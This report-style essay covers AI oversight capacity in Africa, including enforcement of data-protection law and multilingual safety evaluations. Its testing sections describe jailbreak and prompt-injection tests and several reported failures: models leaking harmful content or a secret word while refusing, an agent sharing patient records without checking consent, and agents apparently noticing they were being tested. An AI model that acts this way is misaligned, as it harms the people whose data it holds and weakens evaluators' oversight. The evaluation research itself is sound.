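In July 2025 Nigeria's data commission fined MultiChoice, a South African pay-television company, 766 million naira (about $500,000). TechCabal reports that the fine was for unlawful data transfers and for intrusive processing that affected even people who did not subscribe. The consumer commission's fine on Meta was more than 400 times larger, but the MultiChoice fine shows that Nigeria's data regulator will punish a breach of the transfer rules. A Nigerian hospital would have to consider that risk before sending patient messages to a testing team abroad.

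Uganda secured its first criminal conviction for a data offense in the same month. A court imprisoned a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). Raji and colleagues had found no prosecutions under the 20 laws they studied, so the conviction was a real change. But it depended on having a director to arrest, and most frontier developers have no one in Uganda.

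### No published audit of a frontier model

A news search on December 6, 2026 found no case of an African authority auditing a frontier model. It also found no fine, document demand or formal investigation aimed at the supplier of a general-purpose model or chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek. The search could have missed an unannounced inquiry or a case reported only in the French, Arabic or Portuguese press.

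South Africa's Information Regulator has come closest, but only through a meeting with Meta in September 2026 about the company's camera glasses. *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports the meeting and the regulator's statement that no single law regulates such devices. The glasses are a consumer product, and there is no report that the regulator tested them. That month the regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, spoke in general terms about the compliance questions that new technology raises, according to *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

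Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the first members of South Africa's Information Regulator, argues that an independent institute should regulate AI instead and consult the regulator on data matters (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*).

Kenya's data protection office has issued guidance on AI. Immaculate Kassait, who left as commissioner in November 2026, said in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) that she was concerned about organizations collecting personal data for one purpose and then feeding it into AI tools without telling anyone. Her guidance covers the responsibilities of organizations that handle personal data, so it may influence how a Kenyan bank uses a model, but it does not examine the model itself.

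The lack of cases may partly reflect what people complain about. Kenyans complain about lenders who misuse their data and schools that publish their photographs, where the victim knows what happened and who did it. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with data protection.

The Worldcoin and Meta cases also did not require the technical work that a model audit would. The authorities proved them with contracts, consent forms, privacy policies and correspondence. The Kenyan case involved one technical dispute, over whether the Orb kept people's scans. A marketing firm that worked for the project told the court it had understood that the device deleted every scan after verification. A test could have helped settle this, and the Communications Authority told the court in December 2023 that a government task force was reviewing the device. The judge relied on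 the company's admissions about what it had collected and where it held the data. A regulator that asked a developer how its model behaved in safety tests could not count on similar admissions.

### Weak enforcement and its effect

Foreign companies might reasonably ignore a law that regulators rarely enforce. Kenya publishes enough figures to show how often its regulator acts. *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that Kenya's data protection office received 6,817 complaints in an earlier planning period. The office issued 195 formal decisions, 100 enforcement notices and 12 penalty notices, or one decision for every 35 complaints and one penalty for every 568. By early 2026 it had handled 9,061 complaints in total.

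The size of the backlog is unclear from these numbers, because the office may have settled some complaints informally and rejected others. Wakoba does not report the office's budget, but it started with fewer than ten employees, many of them on loan from other agencies. By 2024 the office had carried out 58 audits and inspections. Even if each covered a different organization, it had reached fewer than 1% of the 7,223 registered organizations it oversaw.

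The office has also reviewed 138 impact assessments. These reviews matter more for AI oversight than the office's penalties do, because they let the regulator question a hospital or bank about a system without first winning a case.

The regulator's decisions can also be challenged in court. In a case reported in November 2026, the High Court overturned an award of 1.25 million shillings against a Nairobi clinic over a surveillance camera because the clinic had not been given a hearing. The judge added that the Data Protection Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The order about the camera stood, and the regulator will rehear the complaint in January 2027. A developer with better lawyers than the clinic's would try to overturn an award in the same way.

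These laws can still matter when enforcement is weak. The Kenyan regulator failed to stop Worldcoin on its own, but the High Court used the Data Protection Act's standards to find the scanning unlawful, and much of the evidence came from the regulator's letters. This worked in Kenya because rights groups were willing to sue, judges were willing to rule against a foreign company, and a ministry could seize the equipment.

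Delay is a bigger problem in cases about AI models than in cases about iris scans. The Worldcoin data could still be deleted in 2025, but a developer may have withdrawn a chatbot model long before a case of that length ends. An order to fix the model would then apply to a product nobody uses, unless the order also covered later versions.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. Regulators announce large fines but seldom announce that a company changed its practice after receiving a letter, so the record may understate what the laws achieve. It may also overstate it, because settlements and abandoned cases get less attention. For example, the Nigerian data commission's case looked like a $32.8 million victory in February 2025, but that was not the final outcome.

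Both of the large cases come from countries with big markets and active courts. Kassait considers even Kenya's position weak, calling its negotiations with multinational technology companies "lopsided" because the country relies on their infrastructure and lacks technical expertise. She also left unfinished a legal reform that would help her office work with foreign authorities on cross-border cases. Malawi or Togo, with fewer users, would have less bargaining power, but either could still use the findings in a larger neighbor's published judgment.

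## Surveys and document studies of government priorities and staffing

African authorities may not have audited a frontier model because their governments have other priorities, or because the authorities lack staff who could do the work. Researchers have studied priorities mainly by reading official documents. There is much less evidence about staffing.

### What governments say about AI

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also covers the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. The introduction gives the number of countries as 12, but the methods section and results table list 13.

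The study rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and its depth, meaning how specific it is about institutions, implementation and monitoring. It distinguished "proximate" safety, which concerns near-term harms such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which concerns longer-term dangers, such as a few states or companies gaining too much power or advanced AI systems pursuing goals that harm people.

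All 14 strategies rated high on development. On safety, Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high, five rated medium-high, South Africa's rated medium and six rated low. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about structural risks, including those from increasingly capable frontier systems.

The finding about structural risks is harder to check than the one about development. The table gives each strategy a single safety rating that combines proximate and structural risks, so a reader can't count how many strategies mention frontier systems. The boundary between the two kinds of risk is also debatable. Iluobe and Selvan treat the discussion of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms in Kenya's strategy as proximate concerns. But their definition of structural risk includes dependence on foreign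 technology and the concentration of corporate power, so Kenya's strategy could count as an exception.

The essay does not mention a second person checking the ratings. A second check matters because the three researchers who coded 20 African data protection laws agreed poorly at first, even though laws are more precise than speeches. Ethiopia, for example, is hard to classify. The table rates its strategy medium-high on safety, but the text groups it with countries that focus much more on adoption, perhaps because its public statements rated low.

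The depth rating is the least informative, because 13 of the 14 strategies are rated "substantive" and only Mauritania's is "moderate". *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale, with less favorable results. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring frameworks. Both studies could be right if many strategies describe institutions that governments have not yet funded. The status of some documents is also uncertain. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, still listed South Africa's strategy as under development in April 2026.

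The choice of documents probably affects the results in both directions. Iluobe and Selvan included only statements in which AI was the main topic, and ministers have good reason to talk about growth when they open an AI conference. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems. On the other hand, they point out that the countries they studied are among the most engaged in Africa, since most African states have no AI strategy.

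They also acknowledge that official statements do not measure a government's capacity. Egypt's strategy rated low on safety, but Onunwa and Shehu score Egypt among the highest for putting AI policy into practice. A government can therefore be fairly good at carrying out AI policy while paying little attention to safety.

### What the Global Index counted

Segun and colleagues reported that only 26.8% of African states showed any activity on AI safety. That figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares national efforts to govern AI, and represents 11 of the 41 African countries covered. For *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) had a researcher in each of 138 countries answer 1,862 questions about November 2021 to November 2023. "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability" was one of the index's 19 topics.

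A country counted as active if its government had adopted a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) or taken an action, or if a university, civil society group or company had started an initiative. This standard was low enough that a country could be among the 11 even if its government had done nothing.

Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three. Its framework was part of a digital master plan that called for a future AI strategy to make systems safe and secure. Segun and colleagues also mention Ghana, whose government was still working on a policy, and Morocco, whose national human rights council had published a report. None of the government efforts they describe involved testing a model.

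The index might also have missed some activity. Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy (2025) note in *Strengthening AI governance* that it relies on public information, which could favor transparent governments over effective ones. They add that it mainly measures whether frameworks exist rather than whether they work.

African governments were behind the rest of the world on AI safety, but inactivity was common everywhere. Adams and colleagues found government activity in only 36% of all the countries they assessed. They also remark that governments can be expected to give AI governance low priority where few people use AI.

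The index's second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. The press release from its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives Africa's average score as 22 out of 100, against 35 worldwide. Kumar and colleagues give Africa's average in the first edition as 5.83. What the index measures changed between editions, so the increase does not show that African governance improved almost fourfold.

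The press release does not update the figure of 11 countries out of 41, but Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) names five countries that recently adopted new measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. Côte d'Ivoire's inclusion is surprising because Iluobe and Selvan rated both its strategy and its public statements low on safety. A government's public statements may therefore be a poor predictor of the measures it adopts.

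In the new edition, about 80% of the African indicators had no framework, and only 21% of the 170 frameworks that researchers found were legally enforceable. Enforceable rules therefore cover between 4% and 5% of the indicators.

### Who could do the work

No published count of technical AI staff in African regulators appears to exist. Most of the available evidence comes from regulators and observers who describe shortages. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the continent's data protection authorities often cannot afford to hire the people they need, and that they lack staff with AI expertise. Internews (2022), a nonprofit that supports independent media, recorded similar problems after a workshop with 11 regulators from Africa and Latin America.

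Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* describes South Africa's Information Regulator as one of the best-resourced authorities on the continent, but reports that it could not retain skilled staff. *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the regulator planned to hire more people despite its tight finances. Lesotho passed a data protection law in 2011, but more than a decade later it had not appointed the commission that would enforce it.

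Kenya's national AI strategy acknowledges a shortage of advanced AI experts, according to *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026). Money alone would not solve this problem quickly. Microsoft, Google and IBM all have research operations in Nairobi, so a Kenyan regulator would have to compete with them for the same few people. Thiga also says that most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies.

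Some support is coming, though much of it is still only planned. *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity* (Njoya, 2026) reports that regulators from 24 African countries adopted a shared roadmap to 2030 in May 2026 and called for stronger national authorities. The same month, a Kenyan policy organization and France's development agency proposed a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa (iAfrica, 2026). Divided equally among the African Union's 55 members, the fund would give each about $3.6 million, which could pay a small team for several years.

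Existing training can create a conflict of interest. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Google as the Center's partner in a project to train African data protection authorities. The training may well be useful, but Google develops frontier models that those authorities might have to examine.

A regulator with a shortage of specialists can still run some kinds of tests. It needs a doctor, a programmer and an account with the developer to check how often a medical chatbot misses the signs of a heart attack. Testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack requires much rarer skills.

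### A survey of students and staff

The most detailed figures on skills come from universities, which train the people regulators might hire. Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 156 people online in five countries for *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, which Microsoft funded.

Respondents expected AI to change their fields, but students had little practice with it. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged 1.43 for engaging in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities. About half of all respondents named cost as an obstacle to learning about AI, and more than a third named poor or expensive internet access. When asked what would help, 76% chose industry partnerships and internships, and 69% chose better computing and laboratory facilities.

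Almost half of respondents (49%) were also unfamiliar with AI policies or regulations, and only 4% called themselves very familiar or expert. Asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69% were unsure and 14% said yes. Rwanda has had such a policy for several years, and 17.5% of respondents were from Rwanda, so some of them must have been unaware of it.

These results are weak evidence about Africa as a whole. Of the respondents, 57.8% were from Ghana, while about eight people were from Kenya and about six from Zambia. Most respondents were under 35, and nearly two-thirds were men. The researchers recruited them through university networks, and people who answer an online survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their classmates. The sample may therefore overstate how much African students know about AI. The survey was not designed to measure government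 staff, so it does not show what officials know.

The Global Center on AI Governance reports that about two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, based on a nationally representative survey with 3,095 interviews. If voters do not know what AI is, they are unlikely to press their government to test it.

### Is it rational to put development first?

Iluobe and Selvan think the argument that AI safety is a luxury has some merit but is incomplete. According to this argument, a government that cannot supply reliable electricity or enough nurses might reasonably leave AI safety until it has met these more basic needs.

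They mainly reply that AI is already causing harm. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also argue that dependence on foreign technology is growing and will be hard to reverse.

The reply works well for near-term harms, but Iluobe and Selvan say that governments already discuss those risks. It explains less well why a government should spend scarce money on the risks that its strategy leaves out. Iluobe and Selvan also write that no country can deal with structural risks alone. A finance minister in Lusaka could conclude that Zambia's spending would make almost no difference to how an American company trains its next model. That reasoning would justify spending little on a national program, but not staying out of a shared one, where each country pays only part of the cost.

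Iluobe and Selvan also deny that safety and development have to compete. They argue that optimistic rhetoric and lobbying by technology companies make the trade-off look more fixed than it is, although they do not trace this lobbying in any particular African strategy. If a health ministry is about to put a chatbot in hundreds of clinics, for example, a test that finds dangerous answers beforehand protects both the patients and the investment.

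Some governments may also want to avoid oversight because they misuse AI themselves. The new edition of the Global Index found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries it covers. A government that uses AI to watch its critics has little reason to create a strong, independent examiner, even if it can afford one.

### Political priority compared with data law

If data law were the main obstacle to oversight, countries with looser storage rules should have done more oversight. The table compares five countries' storage rules with their safety ratings from Iluobe and Selvan.

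| Country | Personal data that must stay at home | Safety in AI strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | All, unless a minister exempts it | Low | Low |
| Rwanda | All, unless the holder has a certificate | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Some, but a local copy is enough | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Nigeria | Some, depending on the sector | High | Medium |
| South Africa | None under the general act | Medium | Medium-high |

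None of the five countries is known to have audited a frontier model, including South Africa, which has the loosest storage rules. This suggests that strict storage rules are not the main reason for the lack of audits, though five countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

Neither Zambia's data law nor South Africa's would prevent a regulator from testing a model with invented questions. If regulators rarely run even these tests, something other than data law must be holding them back.

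It is harder to tell whether that obstacle is low political priority or a lack of staff. According to the new edition of the Global Index, African governments had begun to implement 65.5% of their frameworks on labor and skills, but only 20.5% of those on ethics and sustainability. Since the same governments are responsible for both, the gap suggests that they put more effort into skills. But training programs are also easier to run than oversight, and foreign donors and companies often help pay for them. Le360 reports that the index identifies differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity, not in political ambition, as the cause.

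Data on budgets and job vacancies would help show whether governments lack qualified people or have other priorities. A government that funds ten posts for AI testers but can fill only two is short of people, while one that never funds the posts has other priorities. Onunwa and Shehu's finding that few strategies have budgets fits the priorities explanation better, although a very poor government might want to fund the posts but lack the money.

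Whether a government starts testing therefore seems to depend more on political priority than on data law. Data law would matter more once testing had begun and regulators wanted to use real people's messages.

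## Safety tests of models in African languages

Government institutes and university researchers have tested models for safety in African languages since 2024. Their reports describe what data they used and how they accessed the models, so readers can check directly whether data law hinders such testing.

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes that ran the official tests. The network's reports list Kenya's team as "Kenya AISI", although Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa in 2025.

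### The multilingual exercise

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted to know whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Its first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The report is dated June 2025, and they released it as a research paper in January 2026. The nine participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

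They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models that were already behind the frontier. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili (also called Kiswahili) and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language:

| Harm category | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) | 251 |
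| Privacy | 148 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |

The prompts came from existing test sets. The participants translated more than 6,000 of them, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models, and a third model graded the answers. Staff at each institute then graded the answers in the languages they knew, and their grades replaced the automated ones wherever the two differed. Kenya's team graded the Swahili answers.

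On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not say which model got which score. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results.

The models did worse on jailbreaking prompts in Swahili, and at least one of the two answered only about half of them acceptably. Results in Japanese and Korean were similar. The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category of Swahili prompts, so a Kenyan company's choice of model could matter more than its choice of language.

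Kenya's team noticed that in some answers, models gave part of the harmful instructions before refusing. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same answer. Other answers mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or dealt with a different question.

Automated and human grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%). Swahili was not one of the six, so the automated grader apparently agreed with Kenya's team on at least 95% of answers. That agreement may be inflated. According to Japan's team, the human graders could see the automated grades while they worked, and most languages had few people to check one another's grades. The automated grader also made obvious mistakes in Swahili, such as not counting an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

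### The exercise on AI agents

The same nine participants next tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools, such as email or file search, to carry out a task. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates the publication to July 17, 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the participants ran in English and eight other languages. A separate part of the testing covered cybersecurity.

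Kenya had a larger role than before. Its team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. It also translated the full set into Swahili and graded the results. Most of the other tasks came from public test sets.

The report does not name the two models. Model A was larger and had closed weights, and Model B was smaller and had open weights. The table shows each model's pass rate in Swahili, calculated from the Kenyan team's figures.

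| Type of task | Number of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| Ordinary request, with a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| Ordinary request that needed care | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All | 156 | 51% | 20% |

A model passed a harmful task only if it refused outright. It passed an ordinary task if it completed the task safely or asked for details when it needed them. A model could therefore fail an ordinary task by using a tool incorrectly, without harming anyone, so the low scores partly reflect poor tool use.

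Together, the two models passed about 40% of the English tasks and 35% of the Swahili ones, a difference of roughly 15 tasks out of 312. Seah and colleagues warn that the samples are too small for firm statistical conclusions. The difference between the models was much larger, with Model A passing 48 more Swahili tasks than Model B.

In one failure, Model A complied with requests to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. The tools were simulated, so no real patient was affected. If a Kenyan hospital's AI agent sent real records abroad in this way, the hospital would probably breach Kenya's data protection rules on consent and safeguards.

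Automated grading was much less reliable than in the multilingual exercise. This time the organizers kept the automated grades on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human graders. One grading model disagreed with Kenya's team on 37.7% of the Swahili tasks and another on 41.6%. Swahili, Hindi and Telugu had the highest rates of disagreement. Agents' actions are harder to judge than chat answers, so the separate sheet explains at most part of the rise in disagreement. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, so a regulator that relied on them alone would probably overestimate a model's safety.

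### A contest to find failures

In March 2026 GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association, and Zindi, a platform for data science contests, invited people across Africa to find prompts that make models behave unsafely. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts. The organizers reduced these to 4,216 tests from 307 people and published them on July 29.

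The organizers first checked that each entry had the right format and used a permitted language and target model, then removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Several AI graders scored the remaining entries out of 20, based on whether the attempt was valid and not trivial, whether the model had really failed, whether the contestant had classified the failure correctly, and whether the prompt reflected local culture. Finally, the organizers kept only prompts that consistently produced the same failure when repeated.

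Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1%, Igbo for 9.3%, Zulu for 6.4%, Afrikaans for 3.7%, Amharic for 3.3% and Akan for 3.2%. These eight languages add up to 95%, although tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* treats them as the whole set. GSMA calls them the "top" languages, so the remaining 5% may be in other languages or in mixtures of languages.

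The largest risk categories are harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%), followed by misinformation and cybersecurity (9.3% each). Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7%, or about 325 tests. A health ministry choosing a chatbot could start with those tests, but it would have to add questions about local diseases and treatments.

The benchmark cannot measure how often any model fails, because the organizers kept only the attempts that worked. They kept about one attempt in ten, but that share is not a failure rate either, since they may have discarded many successful attempts as duplicates. tech.africa notes that the published material contains no results for individual models, and GSMA's announcement does not name the models that contestants attacked.

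The contest also produced about ten Swahili tests for every Akan one, a ratio that reflects who entered more than where models are weakest. The use of AI graders is another concern, because they did badly on Swahili in the agent exercise. And because the tests are public, developers can train on them, after which a good score might only mean that a model was trained on the questions.

### When a lack of understanding looks like safety

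A model can appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand harmful requests well enough to help with them. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but an automated grader rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model often failed to engage with the Hausa at all, and it gave helpful answers to only 25.6% of harmless requests.

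*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same problem in Yoruba, where poor comprehension lowered the apparent success of attacks on most models without making them safer. Aya 101 had a comprehension rate of just 28% in Yoruba, even though its developers trained it on African languages. By contrast, attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English.

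Counting refusals has other problems. *AfriGuard* (2026) notes that a model may appear to refuse and still give harmful information, or may refuse harmless requests. A useful test therefore has to include harmless questions and separate refusals from misunderstandings.

### Is the gap with English closing?

The gap in harmful answers between African languages and English seems to be closing for the most capable models, but it is still large for some cheaper models. Models also still misunderstand African languages more often than English.

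The best recent evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. Some prompts were translations of a standard English set, and others described African places, institutions and situations. The researchers classed each answer as harmful, refused or off-target. An off-target answer usually meant that the model had not understood the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group for seven of the 16 models. The figures for African languages exclude Xhosa.

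| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
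| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

Ten of the 16 models gave harmful answers more often in African languages than in English, and six gave them less often. The average difference was only 1.4 points. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that a 2024 study called MultiJail found models roughly three times as vulnerable in languages with little training data. The two studies used different prompts and models, so their results do not show a trend.

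Comparing versions from the same developer is fairer. The gap in harmful answers between African languages and English fell from 7.0 points for GPT-4o to 3.5 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave far fewer harmful answers in African languages and in English, but the proportional drop was larger in English. As a result, it was about 1.6 times as likely to give a harmful answer in an African language as in English, compared with 1.4 times for GPT-4o.

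Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, gave harmful answers to the translated prompts 2% of the time in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. A start-up or clinic with little money is more likely to choose a cheap model, so tests of the most expensive models may give a false picture of what Africans use. The Yoruba result also gives reason not to treat Swahili, the language used in both of Kenya's exercises, as typical of the continent.

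Better comprehension can make a model more dangerous for a time. Off-target answers to the locally written Amharic prompts fell from about 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The newer model apparently understood more of the requests and complied with some of them.

These rates do not measure how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. The researchers discarded locally written prompts that GPT-5.2 refused easily, which made the test harder, perhaps especially for GPT-5.2. They also used an automated grader, and when native speakers checked a sample, its grades matched theirs on 79.8% of answers in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. An average difference of 1.4 points is too small to trust given that error rate. Developers have since released newer models.

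The gap in general ability may be shrinking as well. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on seven language and reasoning tasks. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 (27B) averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in 14 African languages. Gemma 3, at the same size, scored 79.5 and 52.6, which narrowed the gap from 37 points to 27. Even GPT-4.1, the best model in the comparison, scored 14 points lower in the African languages than in English.

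### Did data law affect these tests?

Data localization and transfer rules probably had almost no effect on the language tests. The table compares what the tests needed with what a 2023 medical study that used real records needed.

| Test | Material | Access | Likely effect of data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual exercise | Translated public prompts | Queries | Almost none |
| Agent exercise | Written tasks and simulated tools | Queries | Almost none |
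| GSMA and Zindi contest | Prompts that contestants wrote | Queries | Almost none |
| TukaBench | Translated and locally written prompts | Queries | Almost none |
| Fetal ultrasound study | Hospital scans from five African countries | Models on the researchers' own machine | Consent, transfer and storage rules could all apply |

Transfer and storage rules do not apply to invented prompts that contain no personal data. A prompt that named a real politician would technically contain personal data, but the main examples in TukaBench mention exam boards and cities. Both network reports list their limitations at length, including poor translations, single test runs and a shortage of graders, but neither mentions legal restrictions on data.

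Data law may still have shaped the tests without appearing in the reports, because researchers who expect trouble getting real messages may never ask for them. However, Seah and colleagues give other reasons for their choices. They used simulated tools to avoid causing real damage, and they borrowed tasks because few public ones existed for agents.

A lack of text in African languages and of people who can work with it was a more obvious constraint. Relaxing data transfer rules would not supply translators or test questions in languages such as Luganda and Wolof. Azime and colleagues judge that only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have enough support to rank as at least "emerging" candidates for safety tests. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text for training models.

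Data law could also help testers by defining what counts as a failure. Participants in the agent exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without anonymizing them. A country's health data rules could settle this for tests conducted there. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) already uses a similar method, in which annotators mark conversations in ten African languages as complying with or violating a written policy. The conversations are based on questions from experts, so a tester could check a model against a privacy rule without using anyone's real chats.

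### Tests that need real records

Real records matter when a tester wants to know how a system performs on actual people. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 African evaluation projects, and the clearest example among them is a fetal ultrasound study led by researchers in Barcelona. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans so the researchers could test whether image-reading models worked in poorer hospitals. The researchers could not have used invented scans, because they were studying the differences among real machines and patients.

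Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions received credit for collecting the images, but none of them received credit for design or analysis. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so the African hospitals would not have needed expensive hardware to run the evaluation. Adan and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority. A localization rule that kept the scans in their countries of origin would not have provided any of these.

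Tests of credit systems can also require real records, such as the Nigerian lender's repayment data. A tester can use these records in the lender's office and publish only the totals. If the lending model also runs locally, this avoids transferring any records abroad.

Testers can use invented questions to find dangerous answers from medical chatbots, but they would need chat logs to measure how often real patients receive such answers, and medical records to learn whether patients follow the advice. Some evidence also suggests that invented questions can be too tidy, as in the Kigali example. Akinode and colleagues found that models gave fewer off-target answers when prompts mixed English with an African language, as many people do in everyday speech. Test questions written in formal Yoruba could therefore overstate how often a model misunderstands people in Lagos.

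Some tests of how AI systems handle personal records can use fictional ones. To find out whether a hospital's agent gives patient files to strangers, a tester can fill a copy of the system with fictional patients and ask for their files. The tester needs the hospital's actual software and settings, but the hospital can provide those without exporting patient data.

### Tests that need internal access

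All the language tests above used only the models' inputs and outputs, even for models with downloadable weights. This was enough to compare languages, but it left the testers dependent on whoever supplied the model. For example, Akinode and colleagues have incomplete results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 because the provider withdrew both models during their study.

Adan and colleagues reviewed benchmarking projects and found none with documented access to a model before its release, or to the internals of a closed model. African testers therefore produced their evidence after the developer had decided to release the model. If the developer had let a Yoruba-speaking team test Claude Haiku 4.5 before release, the team might have found the model's weakness in time for the developer to fix it.

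Testers with only query access also cannot determine why a model fails. A model may answer harmful requests in Yoruba because its developer used little Yoruba text in safety training, or because safety training in English did not carry over to Yoruba. Distinguishing these causes requires the developer's training records, and perhaps experiments on the weights. Seah and colleagues describe some agents that appeared to realize they were in a simulation. A tester who sees only outputs will struggle to tell whether such an agent would behave the same way with real bank accounts, and internal access could help.

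Even query access can vary in degree, as Kenya's position in the joint exercises shows. Singapore's institute ran the Swahili tests, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya's team running a model in either exercise. They caution that this may reflect a gap in the reports or a division of work that Kenya accepted. Kenya could now repeat the multilingual exercise by itself, because the prompts are public and the weights of both models can be downloaded. It would need the developer's continued permission to rerun the agent exercise's tests on Model A, and the published reports do not record any right for Kenya to do so.

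## Computing capacity for running evaluations in Africa

Kenya could repeat the network's multilingual exercise because anyone can download both models, but it would need machines to run them. Africa has only a few thousand confirmed chips of the right kind, and most are in one data center in Cape Town that is already full. This shortage seriously hinders some kinds of testing but hardly affects others.

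### Data centers and AI accelerators

Running a large model requires accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A data center that stores records and serves websites may have no accelerators.

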